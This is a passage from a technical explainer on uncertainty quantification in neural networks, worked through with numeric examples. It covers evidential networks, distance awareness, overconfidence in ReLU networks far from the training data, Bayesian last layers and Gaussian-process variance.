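An evidential network reaches high entropy in a different way. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) replaces the softmax function with an output that gives each class a non-negative amount of evidence, eₖ. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If there are K classes and the parameters sum to S, the predicted probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S.

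With ten classes and no evidence, S is 10, the uncertainty is 1, and the prediction is uniform. With 90 units of evidence for "7" and none for the other digits, S is 100, the uncertainty is 0.1, and "7" gets a probability of 0.91. The loss penalizes evidence for wrong classes, so that the total evidence shrinks towards zero when the network cannot classify an example.

Sensoy and colleagues trained such a network on MNIST and tested it on the notMNIST letters, using the same kind of cumulative entropy plot as Louizos and Welling. Their curve was much closer to the preferred bottom right corner than those of the competing methods. Like the earlier plot, theirs covers only the letters. They also found that accuracy on the digits rose when they discarded the most uncertain predictions. The network was therefore not equally uncertain about every digit, but this does not show how much higher its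 entropy was on letters than on digits.

If evidence were a count of relevant observations, it would grow with the training data. With ten classes, the uncertainty would be 10/(10 + 90), or 0.1, after 90 labelled examples of the same kind of input, and 0.01 after 990. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a wide class of evidential methods does not behave like this. These methods' losses train the network towards a target distribution whose spread depends on settings the developer chooses, not on the number of examples, so the supposed epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data.

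Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks are better understood as OOD detectors, and that they succeed at detecting novel inputs despite estimating uncertainty poorly. As with IsoMax, ranking inputs by their uncertainty scores can be useful even when the scores themselves mean little.

### Random-set networks and their competitors

A model can also have high entropy on familiar data without being designed to. *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, introduces random-set networks, which assign belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. To get ordinary probabilities, the method divides the weight on each set equally among its members. For example, a weight of 0.6 on "cat" and 0.4 on the pair "cat or dog" gives 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". The thesis compares the entropy of these probabilities with that of five other methods.

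The hardest comparison used ImageNet photographs as the familiar data and ImageNet-O, which contains pictures from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as the novel data. The competing methods were an ordinary convolutional network, a deep ensemble, an epistemic neural network (a relative of the ensemble that needs less compute) and two approximate Bayesian methods, function-space variational inference and the Laplace Bridge.

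| | Mean entropy, familiar | Mean entropy, novel | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.386 | 6.575 | 0.543 | 0.400 |
| Random-set network | 2.972 | 3.659 | 0.604 | 0.142 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.532 | 1.775 | 0.554 | 0.194 |
| Function-space variational inference | 1.328 | 1.637 | 0.506 | 0.389 |
| Epistemic neural network | 1.395 | 1.617 | 0.547 | 0.596 |
| Laplace Bridge | 2.471 | 1.383 | 0.411 | 0.581 |

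The entropies appear to be in bits, not the natural units used so far, because a ten-class example elsewhere in the thesis has an entropy of 2.70. The maximum for ten classes is 2.303 in natural units. In bits, the maximum for 1,000 classes is 9.97.

The ordinary network had by far the highest entropy on novel photographs of the six methods. But its entropy was almost as high on familiar photographs, and its AUROC was only the fourth best. It was also wrong on 21 percent of the familiar photographs, so over-confidence can account for at most 0.21 of its calibration error (ECE) of 0.400, and the rest must come from under-confidence.

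The Laplace Bridge had lower entropy on the novel photographs than on the familiar ones, and its AUROC was below chance. The random-set network had the largest rise in entropy and the best AUROC, though at 0.604 it was still weak. In the thesis, all the methods used the same training schedule without individual tuning, so the competitors may be capable of better results.

The ordinary network was not under-confident in every experiment. In the thesis, the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean entropy of 0.114 on familiar photographs and 0.930 on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.931. Researchers therefore have to check each trained model for blanket under-confidence, since a method that avoids it on one dataset may not on another.

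A smaller reversal occurred with MNIST digits as the familiar data and pictures of clothing as the novel data. The deep ensemble had higher entropy than the random-set network on the clothing (0.584 vs. 0.530) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.923 vs. 0.939), partly because its entropy was also higher on the digits (0.031 vs. 0.010).

### Language models that decline to answer

A similar problem affects tests of whether language models guess. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions that a model can answer or decline. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model guessed on, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

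A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and less extreme caution also lowers the rate. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 25 percent. A second model that answers 5 correctly, gets 1 wrong and declines 94 has a rate of 1 out of 95, or about 1 percent, although it is far less useful.

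Readers can catch this by looking at accuracy, which is 60 percent for the first model and 5 percent for the second. Model A's low confidence left its accuracy unchanged, but a language model that declines too often lowers its accuracy by skipping questions it would have answered correctly.

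## What is distance awareness, and why aim for it?

A distance-aware model is more uncertain about an input the farther that input is from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) formally defined this property in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* and argued that good uncertainty estimates depend on it.

### The definition

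The definition applies to any model that outputs probabilities for the labels of an input x. The model is distance aware if some summary of its uncertainty, u(x), satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x, training data))

Here d is the distance from x to the training data, and v is a monotonic function, meaning it never switches between rising and falling. The summary u can be the predictive entropy, a variance or another measure. The 2020 definition used the average squared distance between x and the training inputs as d. In 2022, Liu and colleagues dropped the square but kept the rest of the definition.

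They motivate the property with a result about the best prediction for an input whose label the training data say nothing about.

### The worst case outside the training data

Liu and colleagues get this result by treating prediction as a game in which the model chooses probabilities for every possible input and an opponent, called nature, chooses the true labels. The loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or log loss. Training data show nature's choices only inside the training domain, so no model can minimise its average loss over all inputs, however much data it has. Liu and colleagues instead look for the model with the smallest worst-case loss, assuming that nature may choose any labels outside the domain. This is called a minimax problem.

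They solve it in four steps:

1. Every input lies either inside or outside the training domain. The expected loss is therefore the loss inside, multiplied by the probability that an input comes from inside, plus the loss outside, multiplied by the probability that it comes from outside.
2. Nature's choice of labels outside has no effect on the labels inside, so the model can deal with the two parts separately.
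3. Inside the domain, the model keeps the prediction that it has learned from the data.
4. Outside the domain, nature can pick the worst label for each input. The model therefore needs the probabilities with the smallest worst-case loss, and these are uniform.

Only the last step needs much proof. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs receives an input from outside its domain. The Brier score, summed over the two classes, depends on the prediction and on nature's choice:

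| Prediction (cat / dog) | Loss if the label is "cat" | Loss if the label is "dog" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Any lean towards one class lets nature choose the other, at a cost above 0.5. The uniform prediction costs 0.5 either way.

The same reasoning works for any number of classes K. If the correct class has probability pₖ, the Brier score is 1 + Σⱼ pⱼ² − 2pₖ. Nature picks the class with the smallest probability, so the worst case is

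1 + Σⱼ pⱼ² − 2 pₘᵢₙ

The sum of squares is at least 1/K, and the smallest probability is at most 1/K. The worst case is therefore at least 1 − 1/K, and only the uniform prediction reaches this value. For log loss, the worst case is −ln pₘᵢₙ, and the uniform prediction gives its minimum, ln K. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a wider family of scoring rules that includes both.

Putting the two parts together gives the optimal prediction:

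p(y | x) = p_learned(y | x) × P(inside) + (1/K) × P(outside)

Suppose a digit classifier has learned to assign an image a 0.95 probability of being a "7". If the image is certainly inside the training domain, the final probability stays at 0.95. If there is a 0.5 chance that the image is inside, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.525. If the image is certainly outside, the probability falls to 0.1, the uniform probability over ten digits.

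### Both halves of the solution matter

Uniform probabilities are the optimal prediction only outside the domain, so a model that gives them for every input does worse than it could on familiar inputs. For example, suppose that half of a digit classifier's inputs are familiar and half are novel, and that its learned predictions on familiar digits have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 95 percent of the time. The table gives Brier scores, assuming the worst-case labels for the novel inputs.

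| Strategy | Familiar inputs | Novel inputs, worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform everywhere | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confident everywhere | 0.10 | 1.89 | 0.99 |
| Confident on familiar inputs, uniform on novel ones | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The first and third strategies differ only on familiar inputs.

The proof takes the learned prediction as given and does not show that it is good. If training had produced a model like model A, with a confidence of 0.19 on every digit, the formula would still use those probabilities inside the domain.

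### Is a uniform answer right for the letter B?

Suppose a form has a box for a single digit, and someone writes a mark in it that looks like a B. The mark is probably a careless 8 and very unlikely to be a 2. A digit classifier that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 ignores this. The ensemble whose members agreed that the letter "I" was a "1" used the same kind of resemblance.

Suppose 60 percent of such marks are 8s and the other nine digits are equally likely. A classifier that outputs these probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.62, where lower is better, compared with 0.90 for a uniform prediction. If the marks were never 8s, the classifier would score 1.29, while the uniform prediction would still score 0.90. Relying on the resemblance therefore improves the score by 0.28 if it is a good guide and worsens it by 0.39 if it is always misleading.

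Liu and colleagues addressed this kind of objection in a 2022 footnote. They call the uniform prediction conservative and say it assumes that nature is adversarial, so the true label is always as far as possible from the model's prediction, and that all the classes differ in meaning. Their example is a cancer prognosis model, where the worst case is a different cancer that needs a completely different treatment. They accept that a non-uniform prediction can be sensible when a novel input is related to a known class, such as a pickup truck shown to a classifier with a truck class.

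Under this reply, the objection is right about the letter B. The uniform prediction is the safest choice for a model with no information about the label, but the shape of the mark is information. This doesn't count against distance awareness, because a B is fairly close to an 8, and a distance-aware model could give it moderate uncertainty and still favour "8". For example, if the learned probability of "8" is 0.95 and the mark has an even chance of being inside the domain, the formula above gives "8" a probability of 0.525.

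A photograph of a shoe is different because nature has to assign it a digit in the game, but no digit is correct, so there is no real loss to minimise. At most, a digit classifier can usefully warn the user that something is wrong, and a uniform prediction can serve as this warning.

### From the training domain to distance

The optimal prediction depends on the probability that an input comes from inside the training domain. The proof does not involve distance. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues explain that they assume this probability is known to show that a good solution has to use it. If a good solution didn't need it, it would drop out of the formula. They then argue informally that a model can estimate the probability only if it has a good notion of how far an input is from the training data. On this basis they call distance awareness a necessary condition for good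 uncertainty estimates.

The proof supports the weaker conclusion that a model needs some way to detect whether an input belongs to the domain. Distance is one possible proxy for domain membership, but using it this way requires further assumptions.

Le and Zhi (2026), in *ContraMap*, spell out such assumptions for robots that map their surroundings. They train a classifier on observed points and on random points that they label "uncertain". If the classifier learns well, its probability for the extra class is approximately the probability that a point came from the random noise:

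P(noise | x) = a n / (b f(x) + a n)

Here f(x) is the density of the real data at x, n is the roughly constant density of the noise, and a and b are the shares of noise and real data in the training data. If the shares are equal and real data are nine times as dense as noise at some point, the probability of noise there is 0.1. Where there are no real data, the probability of noise is 1.

So far the formula contains only densities. To bring in distance, Le and Zhi assume that the density of real data never rises as the average distance from the data grows. The probability of noise then never falls with distance. They claim only that this probability ranks points correctly by uncertainty, not that it is calibrated.

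Yoon and Kim (2024) rely on a similar assumption in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*. They modify an evidential network so that its logits shrink towards zero where the training data are sparse, as measured among the network's internal representations, or features. Smaller logits make the prediction more uniform. To prove that the modified network is distance aware, they assume that density falls steadily as the average distance between features grows.

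### Average distance and nearest distance

That assumption and the definition's use of an average both fail when the data form separate clusters. Suppose the training data are two points on a line, at −3 and +3.

| Position | Mean squared distance (2020) | Mean distance (2022) | Distance to nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the empty midpoint | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| +3, a training point | 18 | 3 | 0 |
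| +6, beyond the data | 45 | 6 | 3 |

By the 2020 measure, the empty midpoint is closer to the training data than the training points are. If uncertainty rose with this distance, the model would be most certain at the midpoint. For any dataset, the mean squared distance from x to the training points equals the squared distance from x to their centre, plus a constant. The 2020 formula therefore measures how far an input is from the centre, even if there are no data near the centre.

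Without the square, the average is 3 at both training points and everywhere between them. The midpoint no longer has the lowest value, but the average doesn't separate the gap from the data.

Even the standard example of a distance-aware model doesn't fit either formula. Liu and colleagues cite a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance for each prediction, with a kernel that makes a training point's influence fade with distance. If the two labels have no noise and the kernel has a length scale of 1, the variance is 0 at the training points and 0.9998 at the midpoint, out of a maximum of 1. This is the desired behavior, but the variance depends on nearby data, which an average over the whole dataset can hide.

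The assumption about density fails in the same way. If each training point becomes a bell-shaped cluster with a standard deviation of 1, the data are 45 times as dense at +3 as at the midpoint, but the mean distance is also greater at +3 (3.4 versus 3.0). Classes often form separate clusters like these. Yoon and Kim fit one bell-shaped distribution per class, so their own density estimate can violate the assumption in their proof. Their method may still work, because it uses the density directly, without computing the mean distance.

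A better choice is the distance to the nearest training point, which is 0 at −3 and +3 and rises to 3 at the midpoint. Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, use this distance for networks built from adjustable curves, where u(x) is a bound on the prediction error. However, one stray training example makes everything around it look familiar. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes a compromise, the average distance to the K nearest training points. This equals the nearest-point distance when K is 1 and the 2022 average when K covers the whole dataset.

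Researchers often work with an informal version of the property that avoids the average. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) uses a version in which variance is smallest closest to the training data and increases with distance. The paper tests for this on three clusters of 200 points in a plane, and finds it in SNGP and in two methods that need no change to the network's training. It rescales each method's uncertainty to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows where each method is uncertain but not how uncertain it is overall.

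### Must uncertainty actually rise?

A constant function counts as monotonic. If v can be constant, a ten-class model that gives uniform probabilities for every input is distance aware, because its entropy is ln 10 at every distance. The definition would then include the most extreme case of under-confidence on every input. A decreasing function is monotonic too, so the definition would also include a model whose uncertainty falls with distance.

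Liu and colleagues intended neither, but later versions of the definition still allow a constant function. Le and Zhi require a function that is "non-decreasing", which excludes a falling one but not a constant one. Ataei and colleagues write that uncertainty should increase, but their formal condition is only that it does not fall as an input moves away from the nearest training point, so a constant also meets it. They do require a strict increase for the correction they add to their own estimator.

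Requiring v to be strictly increasing excludes the constant model, but it is slightly stronger than the minimax result requires. The optimal prediction is uniform everywhere outside the domain, so its entropy stops rising once it reaches the maximum. A weaker condition would allow this by requiring only that uncertainty never fall with distance and that it be higher far from the data than near them.

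Under either condition, the rise can be tiny. The two-class classifier with a temperature of 20 had almost the same entropy on familiar and novel inputs. If its entropy rose steadily with distance, even by that small amount, the classifier would be distance aware but still badly under-confident on familiar inputs.

### Distance in pixels, meaning or learned features

Liu and colleagues require a "suitable" distance but do not specify one. If any distance were allowed, the definition would be almost empty. Any model that has the same, lowest uncertainty on all its training points would be distance aware if the distance between two inputs were defined as the difference in their uncertainty. The definition is therefore informative only if the distance is not derived from the model's uncertainty.

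The distance between raw inputs, such as the differences between pixel values, can be a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Moving a handwritten 7 slightly to the left changes many pixels but leaves the digit the same. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For sentences, Liu and colleagues therefore want a distance based on similarity of meaning rather than on the number of edits.

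Nobody has an exact formula for distance in meaning, so methods have to approximate it. In 2022, Liu and colleagues argued that a network whose hidden layers roughly preserve distances between raw inputs (a bi-Lipschitz map) also preserves some of the distance in meaning. The guarantee loosens as the two distances diverge.

Even in a simple numeric space, a method can measure the wrong distance. Ataei and colleagues found this in one of their earlier methods, which handled each coordinate separately. With training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the main part of its error bound was correctly zero at both, but it was also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there are no data. Each of those points is 2 units from both training points, but it shares its first coordinate with one and its second with the other.

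Another option is to measure distance between learned features. Two images of the same digit can then be close even if their pixels differ. But a network learns features that help it separate its training classes, and these may not separate familiar inputs from novel ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily because training had not required the network to tell them apart. A standard measure of feature distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

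The best distance also depends on what the novel inputs are. For four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions most useful for detecting a particular set of novel images, and AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one of the networks, the directions that helped with one novel set made detection worse on two others. A developer who does not know which novel inputs will arrive cannot choose the directions this way.

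### Far away but answerable, close but ambiguous

Distance from the training data does not capture every reason for doubt. The smudged numeral that could be a 1 or a 7 may be very close to the training digits, but it lies near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to the other. Liu and colleagues consider distance to that boundary equally important. They recommend using it to find ambiguous inputs when all inputs resemble the training data, and using distance from the data to guard against the worst case when some may not.

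A model can sometimes handle distant inputs. The hospital model trained on men worked about as well for women. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) constructed a more extreme case with the function sin(x² + y²). They trained on 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and tested on points between 2.2 and 4 units from it.

The function repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π, or about 6.28. At 3 units from the origin, x² + y² is 9, so the function has the same value as where x² + y² is about 2.72, which the training data cover. At 2.5 units, x² + y² is 6.25, and adding or subtracting multiples of 2π never brings it into the training range. The data and the repeating pattern therefore determine the function's value at 3 units but not at 2.5, even though 2.5 is closer to the data.

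The training data determined the answers for 56.3 percent of the test points in this way. These points were on average farther from the data than the rest (1.16 units compared with 0.82). A program that searched for formulas found the exact function and answered these points almost perfectly. A detector based on distance would have rejected them, which Rocha and colleagues count as a mistake.

On points that the data settled, a warning based on distance is a mistake only for a model that has found the repeating pattern. Rocha and colleagues also trained an ensemble of six neural networks that had not found it. The ensemble's error was 4.43 on those points and 4.21 on the others, although the function stays between −1 and 1. A warning based on distance would therefore have been right for the ensemble on both sets of points.

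## Why are ordinary networks confident far from their data when Gaussian processes are not?

An ordinary classifier becomes more confident the farther an input is from its decision boundary, whether or not training data are nearby. It can therefore be most confident where it has the least evidence. A Gaussian process (GP) computes its uncertainty from the training inputs, and with a suitable kernel this uncertainty rises with distance from them.

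### Distance from the decision boundary

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier with this problem. With one input x, two classes and a weight w, it predicts

p(class 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w x))

Suppose w is 1, the boundary is at x = 0, and all the training inputs lie between −3 and 3. At x = 2, within the training range, the confidence is 0.881. At x = 10, 7 units beyond that range, it is 0.99995. The entropy falls from 0.365 to 0.0005, although uncertainty should rise with distance from the training data.

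The training inputs affect these numbers only through the weight. For a given weight, the model has the same confidence at x = 10 whether the training set contains a thousand examples there or none.

With more than one input dimension, the logit is the signed distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. An input can therefore move any distance parallel to the boundary without changing the confidence. Liu and colleagues point out that the final layer of a deep classifier works the same way, except that the distance is from the input's internal representation to the decision boundaries.

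### ReLU networks along a ray

The hidden layers could in principle correct this by moving unfamiliar inputs close to a boundary. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the hidden layers eventually fail to do this in ReLU networks, which are very common. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The theorem covers networks of these units, including convolutional and residual ones. For almost any input x, the network's confidence in some class at αx approaches 1 as the number α grows.

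The proof has four steps:

1. Each unit is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one such function per class in each region.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight ray from the origin cannot leave a region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
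3. In this last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the leading class and every other class grows without limit.
4. Softmax probabilities depend on the gaps between logits, so the leading class's probability approaches 1.

For example, suppose three logits grow by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for each unit of α. At α = 10, the largest logit exceeds the other two by 2 and 4, so its class has a probability of 0.867. At α = 50, the gaps are 10 and 20, and the probability is 0.99995.

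The theorem excludes the negligible share of directions in which two classes tie exactly. It also assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, and Hein and colleagues think it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the logits by 20 only makes them grow 20 times more slowly, and the confidence still approaches 1.

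To see how far out the effect begins, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network was 99.9 percent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Pixel values have a fixed range, so most of the resulting images are not valid and the theorem does not directly apply to images. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the pixels back to the valid range, each of their four networks was still more than 95 percent confident on at least 98.7 percent of the noise images.

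They also tried to train networks to avoid this overconfidence. Their method adds noise images to the training data, searches around each one for the variation with the highest confidence, and penalises the network for that confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the mean confidence on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263 and raised the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.981. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which are much more like the training data, the mean confidence stayed at 0.764 and the AUROC at about 0.85. The theorem still held for the new network, although the median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

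The proof requires logits that are piecewise linear in the input, so it does not directly cover networks with smooth activation functions or networks that rescale their activations for each input, as most language models do.

### Other uncertainty scores and ensembles

Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the analysis from confidence to predictive entropy, the variance of the class probabilities, and mutual information, which measures disagreement between predictions. They proved that for a ReLU network, all these scores converge to fixed values as a single input feature, such as a laboratory value in a patient's record, grows without limit. The same holds for the averaged predictions of an ensemble or of Monte Carlo dropout. The theorem assumes that in the last region, every logit of every network changes at least slightly with that feature.

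The fixed value can be high. Suppose that far out along some direction, three of an ensemble's five networks are certain of class A and the other two of class B. The average prediction is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, with an entropy of 0.673, all of which comes from disagreement between the networks. But the entropy is the same at 1,000 units from the data as at 100. If all five networks are certain of class A, the entropy is 0 at both distances.

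How often the networks disagree depends on where their decision boundaries lie. Suppose two linear classifiers separate the same two clusters of points in a plane, and their boundaries cross between the clusters at an angle of 20 degrees. The classifiers disagree only in the two 20-degree wedges between the boundaries, which cover 40 of the 360 degrees around the crossing. Far from the crossing, their average prediction in these wedges approaches 0.5 for each class. In the other 89 percent of directions, both classifiers approach certainty in the same class, and so does their average.

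Ensemble members are trained on the same data, so their decision boundaries tend to pass through the same gap between the classes and gradually diverge beyond it. Averaging their predictions therefore adds uncertainty mainly in a band around the boundary, which widens farther from the data. Elsewhere, as Liu and colleagues note, the ensemble is about as confident as its members.

Ulmer and Cinà plotted uncertainty for two interlocking crescents of points. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ. Mutual information was also lowest around the training data, as it should be. Ulmer and Cinà accept that sufficiently varied networks could detect novel inputs in theory, but consider them unreliable in practice.

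### A Bayesian last layer

An ensemble averages over only a few sets of weights. A Bayesian treatment of the last layer replaces its fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution, which in effect averages over infinitely many classifiers. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that for two classes this keeps confidence below a limit at any distance from the data.

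If the network turns an input into features φ, and the last-layer weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the logit has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ. Averaging over the distribution gives approximately

p(class 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to the distance. The numerator and the square root in the denominator then grow at the same rate, so z levels off. In an ordinary network the variance is zero, so z keeps growing.

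The table applies the formula to the logistic model from above, with a mean weight of 1 and different standard deviations for the weight.

| Standard deviation of the weight | Confidence at x = 2 | Confidence at x = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary model) | 0.881 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.954 | 0.961 |
| 1 | 0.777 | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.689 | 0.690 |

A larger standard deviation lowers the limit, but it also lowers the confidence at x = 2, where the model has training data. Kristiadi and colleagues warn that although a wider prior for the weights reduces confidence far from the data, a prior that is too wide makes the model underconfident on familiar inputs. They therefore chose the width by combining the log loss on familiar data with the entropy on noise.

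In every row, the confidence is still higher at x = 10 than at x = 2. The Bayesian layer caps the confidence but does not make it fall with distance, so this model is not distance aware in the intended sense.

On real images, the method did reverse the order. Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks to separate two easily confused digits, then tested them on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. The ordinary network's average confidence was 99.9 percent on digits and 100.0 percent on noise. Its AUROC was 0.002, meaning that almost every noise image got higher confidence than almost every digit. With the Bayesian last layer, the AUROC rose to 0.996, which is nearly perfect detection, but average confidence fell to 79.4 percent on digits, compared with 67.5 percent on noise.

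The theorem covers only two classes, and results with more classes were mixed. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 fell from 98.7 to 17.4 percent. For one trained on MNIST, it stayed at 99.9 percent, with an AUROC of 0.096. Kristiadi and colleagues had to treat every layer as uncertain to lower the MNIST confidence to 55.6 percent.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) explains why the confidence levels off above 0.5. The mean of the logit grows linearly with distance and its variance grows quadratically, so their effects on the confidence balance. If the variance grew with the cube of the distance, the confidence would fall back towards 0.5. The paper gets this growth by adding a GP to a trained network. The GP corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units spread over the input space, and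 the variance it adds is negligible near the origin, where the paper assumes the data lie.

For the logistic model with a standard deviation of 1, adding a variance of x³/100 would lower the confidence to 0.82 at x = 10 and 0.62 at x = 1,000. But in this simple version the added variance grows with distance from the origin, so it adds little uncertainty in an empty gap between two clusters of data.

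### Why softmax confidence often works anyway

Softmax confidence often detects novel inputs fairly well, even though these theorems suggest it should be useless for this. Pearce and colleagues measured its AUROC at between 0.75 and 0.99 across common image tests, and found that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. They give two reasons why softmax confidence works this well.

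One reason a deep network can be less confident on unfamiliar inputs is that its layers learn to respond to features that separate the training classes, such as the strokes of a digit. A picture of a shoe has few of these features, or has them in unusual combinations, so the network's internal representation of it tends to be shorter than a digit's or to point in a direction between the classes. A short representation shrinks the logits, as a high temperature does, which makes the predicted probabilities more even.

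The other reason is the arrangement of the decision boundaries. Training tends to give the classes weight vectors of similar length pointing in evenly spread directions, which leaves a large low-confidence region between the classes. Pearce and colleagues tested this by fixing the last layer in different arrangements while the rest of a network learned three digits. Accuracy was above 99 percent with every arrangement. On pictures of clothing, the AUROC was 0.989 with evenly spread weights and between 0.695 and 0.736 with three poor arrangements.

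They also argue that two-dimensional plots exaggerate the problem. In a plane, the obvious way to make a novel input is to move a familiar one farther from the origin, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Doing the same to an image, for example by multiplying every pixel by 100, does not produce a realistic input. Realistic novel inputs differ from the training data in other ways, as a picture of a shoe differs from a picture of a digit.

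Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much each problem contributes to failures in practice. For standard networks trained on five image datasets, entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884. Replacing entropy with an estimate of the training data's density in the network's final features raised this to 0.926. They attribute the gain of 0.042 to cases where the softmax function was confident away from the training features, or where ambiguous familiar inputs resembled novel ones. They attribute the remaining 0.074 gap to a perfect score to novel inputs whose features overlapped with those of familiar ones. On these tests, overconfidence far from the data therefore accounted for less of the shortfall than feature overlap, which a better output layer could not have fixed.

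### How a Gaussian process makes a prediction

Radial basis function (RBF) networks do become uncertain far from their training data, as Hein and colleagues proved. These networks place a bell-shaped bump on each training point and compute each logit as a weighted sum of the bumps. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal, and so are the probabilities. For example, if the bumps have a width of 1 and the total difference between any two classes' weights is at most 100, their formula gives each of ten classes a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 once an input is 3.73 units from the nearest training point.

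A Gaussian process can use the same bump, and adds a variance. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. The RBF kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

It is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant ℓ, the length-scale, sets how fast it falls. Before any data arrive, the function has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere. After training on N inputs with observed values y, the prediction at x has

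mean = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, K contains those between every pair of training inputs, σ² is the variance of the observation noise, and I is the identity matrix. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use this model as their example of uncertainty that detects novel inputs.

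With a single noise-free training point whose observed value is y₁, the mean at x is k y₁ and the variance is 1 − k², where k is the kernel between x and the training point. If the length-scale is 1 and the two points are a distance r apart, the variance is 1 − exp(−r²).

The function in the table is the logit of a two-class classifier, with a value of 4 at the training point. A real GP classifier would have only the class label and would need an approximation to infer the logit. The last column uses the same averaging formula as the Bayesian last layer.

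| Distance from the training point | Mean logit | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 3.53 | 0.22 | 0.967 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.63 | 0.898 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.509 |

The mean returns to 0 far from the data because, under the model, the function's values at distant inputs are almost uncorrelated. The observations therefore provide almost no information about the function there, and the prediction is almost the same as it would be with no data.

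In this example, most of the fall in confidence comes from the mean. If the mean stayed at 4 while the variance rose to 1, the confidence would fall only from 0.982 to 0.967. An ordinary network's mean logit keeps growing with distance, so the variance would have to keep growing too to offset it.

The variance formula contains the training inputs but not their observed values. For a given kernel and noise level, two nearby training points therefore reduce the variance by the same amount whether their values agree or conflict. The variance measures how much relevant data the model has, and ambiguity has to be represented by the noise or the predicted class probabilities.

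### The length-scale decides what counts as far

The kernel depends on distance divided by the length-scale. A GP therefore needs a length-scale that suits the data, or its variance will be uninformative. The table gives the variance around one noiseless training point for three length-scales.

| Distance | Length-scale 0.1 | Length-scale 1 | Length-scale 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.0000003 |
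| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0009 |
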